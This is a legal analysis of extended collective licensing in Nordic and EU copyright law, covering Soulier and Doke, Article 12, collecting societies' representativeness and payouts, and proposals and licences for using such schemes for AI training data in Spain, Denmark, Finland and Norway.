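Swedish legislators at first approved ECL one use at a time. After broadcasting and education, they added copying within businesses and public bodies in 2005, archives and libraries in 2013, and press publications in 2022. Each provision covers only the use it describes, so a CMO could not rely on the education provision to license an online bookshop.

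New technology kept creating uses that were not on the list. Denmark therefore adopted a general provision in 2008, and Sweden followed in 2013. Under a general provision, the CMO and the user define the use in their agreement, and the law extends that agreement to non-members if the use would not be possible without the extension. This makes the system faster. The Commission gives the example of emergency licences that the National Library of Sweden and several CMOs set up during the Covid-19 pandemic so that students and researchers could read the library's collections from home.

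General provisions also remove a safeguard, because parliament no longer debates whether non-members should have to accept a licence for each listed use. The user and the CMO decide instead, and both gain from a broad licence. The user gets legal certainty and the CMO gets a more valuable product, as Swedish practitioners acknowledge in the Queen Mary University of London slides *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training*. Government approval can replace part of the lost check. Norway, Denmark and Finland require it for CMOs that want to grant extended licences.

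Some countries bind non-members in other ways. Croatian law presumes that an authorised CMO represents every rightholder in its field who has not opted out. French law gave a CMO a direct mandate over non-members' rights in old books, without requiring it to negotiate a licence first. Two novelists challenged the French scheme, and their case cast doubt on every system of this kind.

### *Soulier and Doke*

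France passed a law in 2012 to bring back books published before 2001 that were no longer sold in print or digital form. The National Library of France listed them in a public database. If neither the author nor the publisher objected within six months, a collecting society called SOFIA took over the right to license digital editions. SOFIA first had to offer the book's print publisher an exclusive ten-year licence. If the publisher declined, SOFIA could license others for five years at a time.

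An author who missed the six-month deadline could still withdraw a book, but only together with the print publisher, or alone if she proved she held all the digital rights. The government ran a six-month publicity campaign with online mailings, leaflets in newspapers and banners on news websites.

Marc Soulier, who wrote as Ayerdhal, and Sara Doke asked France's highest administrative court to annul the decree that put the law into effect. That court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Melchior Wathelet took the view that EU law requires the author's express consent before any use, and that a chance to opt out cannot replace it, according to *Opinion of AG Wathelet in the Soulier and Doke case* (Nérisson, 2016).

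The Court of Justice of the European Union did not go as far, but it also ruled against France in *Soulier and Doke* (2016). It held that an author's rights are preventive, so anyone who wants to copy a work needs consent beforehand. EU law does not say what form the consent must take, so it can be implicit. For example, an author who lets a newspaper put her articles on an open website implicitly accepts that any internet user may read them.

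The judges then held that consent can be implicit only if every author is actually informed of the planned use and of how to stop it. Otherwise she cannot take a position, and her consent is "purely hypothetical". They saw no sign that French law ensured each author was individually informed. They added that nobody could reasonably presume that all authors of forgotten books wanted them revived commercially.

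They also objected to the rules on withdrawal, saying that an author must be able to stop the digital use without the agreement of a publisher that holds only print rights, and without having to prove that nobody else holds other rights in the book. France argued that the scheme served a cultural purpose. The judges accepted that aim but ruled that it could not justify an exception that EU lawmakers had not provided for. According to a study that the Commission cites, nobody added more books to the French database after the judgment.

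The Nordic system differs from the French one, but it is open to the Court's main objection too. The French state simply appointed SOFIA, whereas a Nordic CMO must be representative and must negotiate an agreement before the law extends it. Nordic rules on exclusion are also simpler. The Swedish practitioners think the two systems are fundamentally different. However, a Swedish CMO does not inform every non-member individually either, so by the Court's test a Swedish poet's silence would often not count as consent.

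Nordic governments had relied on a recital of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which says that the directive does not affect arrangements such as extended collective licensing (ECL). Recitals help courts to interpret a law, but they cannot override its articles. In 2017 Axhamn concluded that ECL was a limitation of non-members' rights, and that the judgment confirmed this. EU law allowed only a closed list of limitations, which did not include ECL.

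### Article 12

Sweden and some other member states proposed a solution while governments were negotiating the 2019 copyright directive. The result was Article 12, which the Commission's original proposal did not contain. It allows countries to have ECL or a similar system but does not oblige them to. Under the text of the European Union's directive, a country that chooses to do so must meet these conditions:

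- **The organisation.** The CMO must be subject to the national rules that implement the EU's 2014 directive on collective management.
- **The territory.** The extension covers use only within the country concerned.
- **The use.** The country may apply ECL only in well-defined areas, where asking each rightholder is typically so "onerous and impractical" that a licence is unlikely.
- **Representativeness.** The CMO's mandates must make it sufficiently representative of the rightholders in that type of work, and of the rights it licenses, in that country.
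- **Equal treatment.** All rightholders must receive equal treatment, including in the terms of the licence.
- **Exclusion.** Non-members must be able to exclude their works easily and effectively at any time.
- **Publicity.** A reasonable time before the use begins, publicity must start to tell rightholders what the CMO can license, what it is licensing and how they can exclude their works.

Article 12 corrects most of the faults that the Court found in the French scheme. Authors can opt out at any time, and a rule requiring their publisher's agreement would hardly meet the article's standard of easy and effective exclusion. The article also deals with the Court's point about cultural aims, because EU lawmakers have now provided for the system themselves.

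Article 12 departs from the judgment on how authors must be informed. The judges had looked for a mechanism that informed each author, but Article 12 requires publicity that is effective "without the need to inform each rightholder individually". According to Axhamn, the Swedish government considers that a notice on the CMO's website will generally be enough. This is a low standard, since non-members have little reason to visit the website of a CMO they have never dealt with. In 2021 the Commission found that among the countries with such systems, only France had specific legal rules on publicity, for the old books scheme.

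Article 12 is therefore easier to understand as a limitation of the exclusive right that EU law now permits under certain conditions. It does not make silence count as consent in the Court's sense. The Commission writes that these systems, however efficient, remove choice from rightholders.

### Do the treaties allow it?

EU lawmakers could change EU law but not the Berne Convention, and the Court noted in *Soulier and Doke* that the EU must comply with most of the convention. Critics argue that extended collective licensing breaches its ban on formalities and its three-step test.

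The ban on formalities, which critics of Britain's opt-out plan also cited, covers the exercise of copyright as well as its existence. Critics of ECL say that a poet who has to send a notice to regain control of her poems is meeting a formality. One of Axhamn's two replies is that a non-member who does nothing is still exercising her right, but collectively, so sending a notice is not a condition for having it. This is hard to accept when she does not know that the CMO exists.

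The better reply to the formalities argument is that the convention lets countries limit copyright within the three-step test. If a country may make licensing a use through a CMO compulsory for all authors, it makes little sense to forbid the same system with a right to opt out. *Soulier and Doke* also gives ECL some support. The judges objected to making authors prove who else held rights, but not to making them send a notice, and they accepted that an informed author's silence could amount to consent. The formalities argument therefore depends largely on whether ECL passes the three-step test.

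Some scholars think the test does not apply, because an owner who can opt out keeps her exclusive right. Sweden moved its ECL rules from the chapter on exceptions to a separate one to make the same point. Axhamn disagrees, because the user may copy without asking until the owner objects. Nordic legislators and scholars have traditionally taken his view.

If the test applies, ECL must first be confined to certain special cases. Provisions for listed uses probably meet this requirement, as the Danish scholars Thomas Riis and Jens Schovsbo concluded about Denmark's. A general provision has no fixed limits, so its defenders say courts should examine each agreement rather than the statute. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can declare a general provision safe in advance.

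The second step forbids conflict with normal exploitation. Like the opt-out exception, ECL satisfies this step more easily when it covers uses that owners could not have sold anyway. Defenders add that many authors of similar works have accepted the terms, so the use can hardly be abnormal. This argument is weaker for a non-member whose business differs from the members'. For example, a photocopying licence that suits novelists could ruin a textbook publisher that depends on sales to schools. The first broadcasting law avoided this problem by leaving out stage works, which had their own working market.

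The third step requires that the harm to owners not be unreasonable. Payment and the right to leave reduce that harm, so Axhamn ranks ECL as less harmful than a compulsory licence, a statutory licence or a free exception. Both safeguards depend on the CMO, which has to find non-members and tell them what it is doing.

Another treaty rule, national treatment, requires countries to give foreign authors the same rights as their own. Foreign authors are more likely to be non-members, so a CMO that favours its members will usually favour domestic authors. The equal treatment rule formally addresses this problem, but whether foreign authors are treated equally in practice depends on how each CMO distributes its money.

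### Norway's online bookshelf

The National Library of Norway has digitised its entire book collection, including books still in copyright. Under an ECL agreement, it shows the copyrighted books to readers on a website called Bokhylla ("the Bookshelf"). According to Kopinor's *Bookshelf agreement*, the purpose is to open up books that the public would otherwise struggle to find or might forget.

Kopinor is the CMO that signs for the rightholders. Its member organisations, listed in its *Bokhylla-avtalen* (2024), represent novelists, translators, journalists, photographers, composers, publishers and others. This breadth matters because one translated, illustrated book can contain works by several of these groups.

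Under the first long-term agreement (Kopinor, 2012), which covered books published up to 2000, the library paid 0.36 kroner for each page it kept online in 2013, 0.34 in 2014 and 0.33 a year from 2015. According to Artdaily's *Literature goes online for free in Norway*, the site had 135,000 works by early 2014, and the library was planning for 250,000.

A new agreement took effect in 2024 and added books published from 2001 to 2005. Kopinor's *National library* gives the total as 400,000 books. The library now pays a fixed 24.5 million kroner a year in 2023 prices, which rises with inflation, as Kopinor's *Ny Bokhylla-avtale 2024* explains. The price per book is therefore:

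24.5 million kroner ÷ 400,000 books ≈ 61 kroner a book each year

That is a little over €5. At the old rate of 0.33 kroner a page, a 200-page book earned 66 kroner, so the price per book has probably fallen slightly, and by more after inflation.

At an illustrative $25 per contact, writing to the owners of 400,000 books would cost $10 million, or a little over four years of the licence fee. Over a long period, ECL therefore doesn't save the library much money. But the $10 million would pay only for letters, and the library would still need to buy licences from the owners who replied. Under ECL, the library can show nearly the whole collection, and its money goes to rightholders, apart from what Kopinor and its member organisations deduct.

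Kopinor pays authors and publishers individually where it has enough data, and passes the rest of the money to its member organisations to share out. The first agreement set the same price per page for a bestseller and a regional almanac from the 1930s. A flat price favours the almanac's author over the bestselling novelist, who has the most reason to exclude her books.

An author or publisher can exclude a book simply by writing to Kopinor. The author does not need her publisher's agreement, which was required in France. Earlier exclusions remain valid under the 2024 agreement, but owners have to give separate notice for books from 2001 to 2005. The Commission found that owners rarely exclude their works in the EU countries it studied. Even if owners excluded one in a hundred of the Norwegian books, the library would keep 396,000 of the 400,000 titles.

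The agreement's limits on readers also make it easier for owners to accept. Only people with a Norwegian IP address can read the copyrighted books, and they cannot download or print them, though readers abroad can apply for six months' access for purposes such as research, education or professional translation, according to the National Library of Norway's *Digital access from abroad*. A novel on the site therefore competes only weakly with the edition in the shops. A licence that let the library hand over the files would be much harder to reconcile with the second step of the three-step test.

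### Britain's unused regulations

Britain introduced ECL by regulation in October 2014, the same month as its orphan works scheme. The government can authorise a CMO that applies to license non-members' works for up to five years at a time, if the CMO is sufficiently representative and its own members consent. No British CMO appears to be running a licence on this basis. The *ECL background paper* from IFLA, the international library federation, has a chapter on the British experience.

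Part of the explanation is probably that British CMOs already had a simpler tool. Since 1988, British law has read a promise of compensation into photocopying licences that do not make clear which works they cover. If a non-member sues a school for copying within the apparent scope of the licence, the CMO has to pay. Nordic music societies had made broadcasters much the same promise before 1960, but the promise failed there, mainly because of the criminal penalties.

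The regulations were also badly timed. Two years later, *Soulier and Doke* made any such scheme legally risky in the EU, to which Britain then belonged. Article 12 removed much of that risk in 2019, but Britain left the EU without adopting the directive.

The British government also wrote the rules before any CMO and user had an agreement to extend. The Swedish practitioners describe the opposite order: "First came the organisations, then the agreements, and after that the regulation". In 1960 the Swedish parliament legalised a practice that broadcasters and societies had already settled between themselves, so the law had users from its first day.

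## Who may speak for non-members, and are they paid?

An extended licence binds people who never chose the collecting society that signed it and had no say in its terms. To justify this, lawmakers require the society to be representative and to pay non-members on the same terms as members. Both conditions suit radio and school photocopying better than a training collection gathered from millions of websites.

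### How many members are enough?

Article 12 of the EU's 2019 directive requires a CMO to be "sufficiently representative" but sets no percentage, and national laws are hardly more precise. According to the European Commission, a CMO must represent a "substantive" number of rightholders in Denmark and Sweden, and a "significant" number in Hungary. In Slovakia it must represent the highest number, so a small CMO can qualify if the others are smaller.

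The Commission adds that a representative CMO need not have mandates from a majority. Yet Axhamn writes that a Swedish CMO must represent a majority of authors whose works are used in Sweden in the relevant area. The phrase in the Swedish statute, *ett flertal*, can mean "a majority" or "a good number", which may explain the disagreement. In a field with 50,000 authors, the first reading requires 25,001 mandates, while 5,000 might satisfy the second.

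Denmark's *Copyright, Act (Consolidation)* (2006), in its English translation, requires the organisation to represent a substantial number of authors whose works are used in Denmark. The Danish culture ministry, Kulturministeriet (2026), instead uses Danish wording that means a substantial part. This is a stricter test, because 20,000 writers are a large number but a tiny part of everyone whose English texts Danes read. The ministry also has to rely on the applicant for evidence. When it approved a licence for newspaper material, it noted that Tekst & Node, the Danish CMO for text, had described its own representativeness in its application.

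The UK's *Copyright and Rights in Performances (Extended Collective Licensing) Regulations 2014* require a collective management organisation's (CMO's) representation to be "significant". The term covers both the rightholders it acts for and the rights it holds, but the regulations set no percentage. The CMO must already license works of the same type collectively, so one cannot be set up solely to license non-members' works.

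The British rules, unlike the Danish provisions, also require a vote, in which a substantial proportion of the members who vote must give informed consent to the extended scheme. If 3,000 of a CMO's 100,000 members vote and 2,000 say yes, two thirds of the voters have agreed, but they make up only 2% of the members.

A large membership is not enough for a CMO to represent writers on AI training, because photocopying mandates do not cover training. Guibault and Schroff (2018), in *Extended Collective Licensing for the Use of Out-of-Commerce Works in Europe*, treat the mandate as a separate element of representativeness. Suppose 80% of a country's writers belong to a CMO and 48% of those members authorise AI training (the share who said yes to a training licence in the ALCS survey). The CMO then speaks for about 38% of the country's writers on training, although it may speak for 80% on photocopying.

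### People, works or income

Regulators also have to decide what to count. Suppose a country has 50,000 writers, whose 4 million works earn €100 million a year, and three societies with no members in common:

| Society | Writers | Works | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 2,000 (4%) | 100,000 (2.5%) | €60 million (60%) |
| Journalists | 8,000 (16%) | 2.4 million (60%) | €30 million (30%) |
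| Hobby writers | 30,000 (60%) | 800,000 (20%) | €1 million (1%) |

Each society would pass a majority test on one measure and fail it on the other two.

Counting people fits the idea of consent best, because every non-member loses the same choice, however much they have written. Counting works shows a developer how much of the corpus already has its owners' agreement, but it lets a few prolific owners decide for everyone else. Income is the easiest measure to document and shows who has experience of negotiating, but it favours people who already sell their work. Since training has earned most writers nothing, a regulator would also have to use figures from book sales or photocopying instead.

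The European Commission reports that Hungarian law takes all three into account. None of the societies in the example would do well under such a rule, which seems right, because none of them can speak for writers in general. The three could do so together, and Danish law lets the minister approve a joint organisation made up of several societies. One formed from these three would represent 80% of the writers, 82.5% of the works and 91% of the income.

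### Who could represent the web?

A representative CMO is easiest to find when the corpus contains one kind of work. Kopinor's *Trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), a licence for the National Library of Norway to train language models, defines the training corpus as press publications. Kopinor therefore has to show that it represents the people who write, photograph and publish for the press. A web corpus contains nearly everything people publish, much of it by people no CMO has tried to recruit.

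Sweden has one of the best-organised systems in the world. According to the Queen Mary University of London slides, the 14 member organisations of Bonus Copyright Access, Sweden's main text and image CMO, cover fiction and non-fiction, educational material, newspapers and periodicals, sheet music and lyrics, visual art and photography. The slides do not list blogs, forum posts or computer code.

A blog post is a literary work in law, so a writers' society could argue that it already represents this type of work. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how a regulator defines the category. If a society has mandates from 30,000 of a country's 40,000 published authors, it represents 75% of them. If the regulator also counts a million bloggers, the figure drops to about 3%.

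Forum users are even harder to organise. Many write under false names, and some of their posts are too short for copyright. A user usually keeps the copyright in her longer posts but grants the forum a broad licence when she accepts its terms. Reddit has sold Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts. A forum with such a licence has no mandate to negotiate for its users and no duty to share the money with them.

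Programmers publish much of their code under open-source licences, which allow anyone to copy it, often on condition that the copier credits the author. If a CMO licensed this code to an AI developer, it could collect a fee the programmers never asked for and release the developer from having to credit them.

Photographers have societies, but these recruit professionals, and most photographs online are taken by amateurs with phones. Guibault and Schroff point out that producers traditionally license films themselves rather than through a CMO. Even in music, where collective management is oldest, they found that Germany's GEMA had fewer members than Sweden's STIM, although Germany has more than eight times as many people.

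Every CMO has difficulty representing foreign authors. The Danish and Swedish tests count authors whose works are used in the country, wherever they live, so a Swedish society that wanted to license a largely English corpus would need mandates from many American and British authors. CMOs exchange mandates through reciprocal agreements, and regulators count these, but each agreement covers only the foreign society's own members and the rights they have granted it. The Queen Mary slides, by Swedish practitioners, list cross-border representativeness among the problems specific to AI.

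For out-of-commerce works, EU law excludes collections that come mainly from outside the EU unless the CMO also represents rightholders from the country in question. Article 12 contains no such limit. An American blogger's protection therefore depends on how strictly a national authority reads "sufficiently representative".

Without a representative CMO, there is no licence for the law to extend. A library can then use an exception for out-of-commerce books, but Article 12 has no equivalent. The developer needs another legal basis, such as the EU's opt-out exception, or has to leave the works out.

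Governments can help new societies to form. The Swedish state gave rightholders incentives to join CMOs, according to the Queen Mary slides. But a blogger who expects a few cents has little reason to join one. If the type of work were defined broadly enough for novelists to license blogs, coverage would rise quickly, but novelists would be selling permission on behalf of a million others whose interests they may not share. A careful regulator would treat blog posts as a separate type of work and leave them out until some body has real support among bloggers.

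### Conflicts inside a society

Authors and publishers often belong to the same CMO and compete for the same fees. In 2015, in a case involving the Belgian society Reprobel, the EU's Court of Justice held that a country may not give publishers part of the authors' compensation for copying unless the publishers must ensure that authors benefit from it. In 2016, in a case brought by the writer Martin Vogel, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the German society VG Wort had no right to pay publishers a flat share of its income, generally half. The EU's 2019 directive then allowed countries to give publishers a share again.

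These disputes concerned statutory payments, but fees for AI training would pass through the same societies and raise the same question. Non-members are affected by the answer but have no part in deciding it. A 2011 memorandum on out-of-commerce books, which Guibault and Schroff discuss, required authors and publishers to be "appropriately represented" in a society's main decision-making bodies, whereas Article 12 does not mention those bodies.

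Members also disagree about whether to license training at all. A CMO pays its staff out of the fees it collects, so a refusal costs it money. The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Danish Presidency* (2025), a reply to a questionnaire from EU governments, shows how this can shape a society's priorities. The society has 33 member CMOs, which represent more than 174,000 screenwriters and directors. It was open to extended licences, compulsory collective management or a statutory right to payment, provided that authors were paid. The last two would leave an author no way to refuse. But the society also wanted the EU to return to opt-in consent if talks with AI companies failed.

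A CMO's AI scheme can hide this disagreement because rightholders who object may not join. If half of a country's writers oppose AI training and therefore withhold their mandates, nearly everyone in the scheme favours licensing. The CMO can then report near-unanimous support from its members and extend the licence to the writers who stayed out. A regulator would therefore need to ask why rightholders withheld their mandates, as well as count how many gave them. Exclusions give some evidence, and Guibault and Schroff suggest that a society might no longer count as representative if a large number of rightholders withdrew.

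Foreign rightholders have even less influence. In *UK Extended Collective Licensing*, Mendis and Stobo (2014) saw a risk of conflicts involving them and hoped that the codes of practice Britain required of CMOs would prevent such conflicts.

### Where a non-member's money goes

Suppose a developer pays a CMO a lump sum of €10 million to train on a corpus of 1 trillion tokens. The CMO keeps 10% for its costs and has to divide the other €9 million. It uses a distribution key, a rule that decides how much each work earns. For school photocopying, the key rests on rough statistics from a few schools. Training has no readers to sample, so the length of each work is an obvious basis:

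€9 million ÷ 1 trillion tokens × 130,000 tokens = €1.17 for a novel

A blog post of 1,000 tokens would earn less than one cent. If the corpus contained 500 million works and the CMO paid a flat rate for each, the novel and the blog post would each earn just under two cents. The CMO's members choose the distribution key, which affects who is paid more.

A rule that treats members and non-members equally can still produce unequal results. If a CMO pays only for registered works, for example, members know that they have to register, but non-members may not.

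The Society of Audiovisual Authors argues that CMOs can pay even smaller authors because they exist to handle mass uses. This is convincing for radio, where stations can report each song and a popular song earns a significant sum. But under a training licence with these figures, finding one unknown novelist would cost far more than the €1.17 she is owed.

According to the European Commission's report, CMOs say they mostly find non-members themselves, through databases, their own websites and other CMOs. Claims from individual non-members are fairly rare. Some CMOs send money for unaffiliated foreign authors to a society in the author's country, but an author who belongs to no society is not a member there either. The report relies heavily on the CMOs' own descriptions of these payments and gives no amounts, so it cannot show what share of the money reaches non-members.

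In the United States, the Mechanical Licensing Collective administers a statutory licence for songs on streaming services, which covers songwriters whether or not they have joined. In February 2021 the services handed it about $424 million in past royalties that they had not matched to an owner, even though they log every play and so keep much better records than any school.

Unclaimed money eventually goes to someone else. Under the EU's 2014 directive on collective management, a CMO that receives a fee in 2026 must normally pay it out by the end of September 2027. If it cannot find the owner, it must keep the money in a separate account until the end of 2029. After that, the CMO's general assembly, which consists of its members, decides how to use the money, although national law may give the owner longer to claim. Members therefore gain when the search for a non-member fails. EU countries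 may limit how the money is used, for example to social, cultural and educational activities.

Britain's unused regulations set the same deadlines for the first three years, after which unclaimed fees go to the government. The government must hold them until eight years after it authorised the scheme, and may then spend them on social, cultural and educational activities that benefit non-members. It therefore holds later fees for less time. If it authorised a scheme on 1 January 2027, it would hold unclaimed fees from 2027 for about four years, but could spend those from 2031 almost as soon as it received them.

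A British non-member could also challenge her share within three years, with evidence that a reasonable fee would have been higher or that the licensee had used her work more. In Denmark, a tribunal can set a non-member's individual payment, but her claim lapses three years after the end of the year of use unless she has demanded payment in writing. A writer who learns in 2032 that a company trained on her blog in 2027 would be too late to claim.

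Some societies spend part of their income on collective purposes from the start. For the levy on blank tapes and discs, the Danish act of 2006 set aside a third of each year's payments for purposes common to the groups that the collecting organisation represented. Such grants make more sense than millions of one-cent payments. But the person who receives a grant may not be the person whose work earned the money, so a fair fund would have to accept applications from non-members.

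### What the 2014 directive leaves out

The European Union adopted Directive 2014/26/EU after CMOs and governments had followed an earlier recommendation on good management unevenly. The directive lets members choose a CMO anywhere in the EU, grant it only some of their rights, withdraw them later and still license non-commercial uses themselves. Every CMO must act in the best interests of the rightholders it represents, and must publish its tariffs, its distribution policy and a yearly report.

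Non-members receive only some of these protections. According to the European Commission, a CMO must let them communicate with it electronically, give them certain information and deal with their complaints. The duty to look for missing owners also covers them. But they have no vote in the general assembly, which approves the distribution policy and decides what happens to unclaimed money. To get a vote, they have to join, which means giving the CMO a mandate.

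Non-members also see little of the accounts. The yearly report gives totals for each category of rights and type of use, and Guibault and Schroff point out that an individual cannot work out from these what the society owes her. The directive requires societies to send individual statements only to rightholders to whom they have already attributed or paid money. A non-member whom the society has not identified therefore receives no statement, although she needs one most.

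Guibault and Schroff also describe how the freedom to choose a society can work against extended licensing. The 2014 directive encourages CMOs to compete for members across borders, while extended licensing relies on one society representing a whole field in one country. The more this competition succeeds, the harder it becomes for any national society to qualify as representative.

A CMO also depends on users to report whose works they have used. As Axhamn explains, the directive obliges users to give a CMO the information it needs to distribute the money, but only what is reasonable, necessary and at their disposal. When an AI developer cleans web pages for training, it may delete the author's name. Unless the licence requires the developer to keep names and web addresses, the CMO will have a lump sum but no list of the people to pay.

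## What happens when extended licensing is applied to AI training?

Spain was the first EU country to propose extended collective licensing (ECL) specifically for generative AI. The Ministry of Culture opened a consultation on a draft decree on 19 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Culture opened consultation on draft Royal Decree* (2024), and the minister suspended the plan on 29 January 2025. Collecting societies in Denmark, Norway and Finland have since begun to license AI uses, but for much narrower purposes than Spain proposed.

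### Spain's draft decree

In the preamble to the *Proyecto de Real Decreto* (2024), the ministry predicted that many owners would reserve their rights under the EU's opt-out exception, as some large owners and CMOs already had. It feared this would hold back AI systems of strategic importance to Spain. It also believed many of these owners would accept training under a licence. The government planned to introduce the licence by royal decree, a regulation that needs no vote in parliament.

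Under the draft, a CMO would have had to apply to the ministry for a certificate of representativeness before offering an extended licence. The ministry would have considered the size of the CMO's repertoire and membership and whether other CMOs worked in the same field, but the draft set no threshold. The CMO would also have had to explain how it would share out the money.

After obtaining the certificate, the CMO had to announce the planned licence in Spain's official gazette, name the developer and wait at least ten working days before granting it. It did not have to inform owners individually. The licence could last up to three years and cover any type of work. It allowed only reproductions and extractions for developing general-purpose AI models, the same acts that Article 4 covers.

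An owner who had not authorised the licence could exclude her works at any time by filling in a form, even if she was a member of the CMO. The licence would stop applying to her within ten working days, and the CMO had to notify the developer in that time. The developer then had ten working days from the notice to stop using her works. If both took as long as allowed, the developer could keep using them for four weeks after she submitted the form, the last two without a licence.

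The draft promised non-members equal treatment in the distribution of fees, but only if they told the CMO they wanted a share. A novelist who never read the gazette would have had their work licensed without being paid.

### Who objected

Stage directors, book translators, illustrators and an audiovisual alliance campaigned against the plan under the slogan #ASÍNO ("not like this"), as Bustamante (2025) reports in *Interruption of adoption of draft royal decree*. A federation of the CGT trade union called it an "expropriation of copyright". Only SGAE, Spain's main society of authors and publishers, backed the decree, and even it wanted more protection for authors.

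None of the decree's seven articles released developers from claims over earlier copying, although opponents feared that technology companies would use it to legalise their past training. Opponents were right that it allowed training without authors' explicit agreement, at least for non-members. The notice period made this worse, because a translator would have had two weeks to spot an announcement in the gazette before the licence could begin.

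The digital rights group Xnet proposed a different scheme, with less paperwork and fair tariffs for non-profit and open-source developers. EARE (2024), an alliance of research organisations, urged Spain to avoid fragmentation, a concern that applies to any national licence for a technology sold across borders. CMOs elsewhere in the EU seem keener on ECL than Spanish authors were. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Council's 2025 questionnaire found that CMOs preferred it to the alternatives.

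### What Nordic societies license

Danish rightholders' organisations lobbied in 2023 for a special extended collective licensing provision on text and data mining (TDM). The culture ministry decided that Denmark's general provision could "fill the gaps" left by the TDM exceptions, as Foged (2024) explains in *Extended collective licensing for text and data mining (AI)*. The ministry proposed adding mediation because it expected negotiations with large technology companies to be difficult.

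The ministry approved the first such licence, for Tekst & Node, on 8 December 2025. It covers the use of literary works in AI tools that schools, institutions and companies use internally. Foged (2026), in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*, assumes that the licence applies both to reserved works and to uses that the exception does not fully cover. It allows a teacher to put a short story into an AI tool for a lesson, but does not allow a company to build a new chatbot with the works.

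Finland's Kopiosto has similarly extended its copying licence for companies and public bodies, which since 1 January 2026 has also covered the use of works in internal AI applications, according to its *Frequently asked questions about the AI extension*. In 2025 it added a separate category for AI training and development to its agreement with authors, who have to accept the change before Kopiosto can act for them. Its *Submission to the European Commission* (2026) describes its licences in general as based on such mandates, with support from Finland's ECL provisions. Those provisions normally let owners prohibit a use, except for photocopying and retransmission, according to the Finnish Ministry of Education and Culture's *Extended collective licensing*. A non-member's right to leave an AI licence could therefore depend on which provision the CMO relied on.

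Norway has an agreement specifically for AI training. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), which the National Library signed on 19 December 2025, allows the library to train language models on text from Norwegian newspapers. The library pays 45 million kroner a year, almost twice what it pays to show 400,000 books online. The agreement excludes magazines, the specialist press and all pictures. It covers non-members only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as representative for this use.

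The National Library of Norway may publish the finished models but not the training corpus. It releases the models under an adapted version of a common open-source licence that limits their use, and it must act against users who break the terms. Nobody may use the material to build a specialised model that can deliver a news service, which protects the newspapers' main business.

The library may start from a model that someone else has trained, but the agreement expressly does not cover that earlier training. A Norwegian model could therefore be trained first on an unlicensed copy of the web and then on licensed newspapers. The library and Kopinor were also not certain that the ECL rules cover the library's own training, and they agreed to share the cost of non-members' claims equally if the rules do not.

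Smaller organisations in Sweden were considering extended collective licensing for a Swedish language model in late 2024, according to Queen Mary University of London's *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024). The best-known Swedish AI licence, STIM's music licence, is opt-in.

None of the Danish, Finnish or Norwegian licences allows a company such as OpenAI or Mistral to train a general-purpose model. Their customers are schools, offices and a state library, which are used to buying licences from CMOs. A developer that thinks it can train without paying has no reason to negotiate, and Danish law doesn't oblige it to. Denmark's Expert Group on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence points out that a company can stay away from mediation. The group wants a specific ECL provision for AI and a tribunal that can settle the terms. It also proposes testing final-offer arbitration for the press,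 in which each side makes an offer and an arbitrator must choose one.

### Paying for what is already free

Some of the copying that Nordic CMOs license may need no permission. In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's finance ministry, considers it fairly clear that an AI service needs permission to include protected works in its output, and that nobody needs permission for a use that an exception clearly covers. She therefore asks whether CMOs that extend their licences to exempt uses comply with the EU's 2014 directive on collective management, which in her view requires them to license responsibly.

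The directive requires CMOs to negotiate in good faith and to set tariffs that are reasonable in relation to the economic value of the use. Suppose a company pays €1,000 a year for its staff to use articles in AI tools, and Article 4 already permits 40% of that copying. A reasonable fee would be about €600, because the CMO has no right to forbid the copying that Article 4 permits.

CMOs can fairly reply that a blanket licence saves companies from having to work out where the exception ends, which is uncertain because courts are still deciding which reservations are valid and how much of generative AI counts as TDM. That certainty is worth something, but less than the full price of a permission, and customers can only judge the price if the CMO explains which uses it thinks are exempt. The schools and companies that pay for the licences bear the cost of any overcharging, while non-members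 lose nothing and may even gain a little.

### When an extended licence meets Article 4

The same overlap determines how much an extended licence can cover for training. If Szpunar is right that Article 4 normally covers training, a developer needs no licence to train on a blog whose owner has not reserved their rights. National ECL laws cannot change that, because every member state must provide the exception, while Article 12, which permits ECL, is optional. ECL would therefore offer nothing to owners who stay silent, although Nordic lawmakers designed it for them.

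Published accounts conflict on how extended licensing applies to works whose owners have reserved their rights. Wolters Kluwer writes that national ECL can operate only where an owner has made a valid reservation, but later that it remains available only for authors who have not opted out. If "opted out" means having made a reservation, the later passage must be wrong, since developers can already train on unreserved works for free. The passage makes sense only if "opted out" means excluded from the extended licence. In Foged's more consistent account, owners who have reserved their rights can still license them, individually or collectively, and a collective licence can extend to those who are not members of the collecting organisation. An owner who wants no training at all must then both reserve their rights and exclude their works from the extended licence, which she calls a double opt-out.

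The wording of the directive supports Foged. A reservation under Article 4 removes a work from one exception, so the ordinary exclusive right applies again, whereas an exclusion under Article 12 removes the work from a licensing scheme. Neither article equates the two. The Spanish ministry drafted its decree on the same assumption. It expected owners to make reservations, offered a licence for exactly the acts those reservations would block, and gave owners a separate form for exclusion.

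There are serious arguments against using ECL for reserved works. A recital of the EU's AI Act tells developers to obtain authorisation "from rightholders" before mining these works, and it is odd to treat permission from a CMO as the owner's when she gave it no mandate. Article 12 also requires exclusion to be easy, which is hard to square with making an owner who has already reserved her rights opt out again. And ECL is only for uses where asking each owner is too onerous. It is doubtful that this is true of the large publishers that reserve their rights most often, because developers already buy licences from them directly.

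The best reading probably depends on what the reservation expresses. An owner who writes "no AI training under any licence" has given a developer all the information that an exclusion would, and treating her as still available would make the right to exclude nearly meaningless. A line in robots.txt that blocks GPTBot is more ambiguous. Condé Nast removed such a block after selling OpenAI a licence, so for some owners a reservation is a way to open negotiations. The line may also come from a web host's default settings, or from a newspaper whose freelance writers would like to be paid for AI training on their work.

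Coverage depends heavily on whether reserving a work also excludes it from the extended licence. Suppose a developer wants 10 million works, of which owners have reserved 1 million, and a CMO has training mandates for 200,000 of the reserved works. If every reservation counts as an exclusion, the extension adds nothing to the 200,000 works that an ordinary opt-in licence would cover. If no reservation does, the extension adds up to 800,000 works, or 8% of what the developer wants, though owners can still exclude theirs.

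On Foged's reading, a non-member's choices have these results:

| What the non-member does | What a developer may do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Train without paying |
| Excludes her works but makes no reservation | Train without paying |
| Makes a reservation but does not exclude her works | Train under the extended licence, which gives her a claim to a share of the fee |
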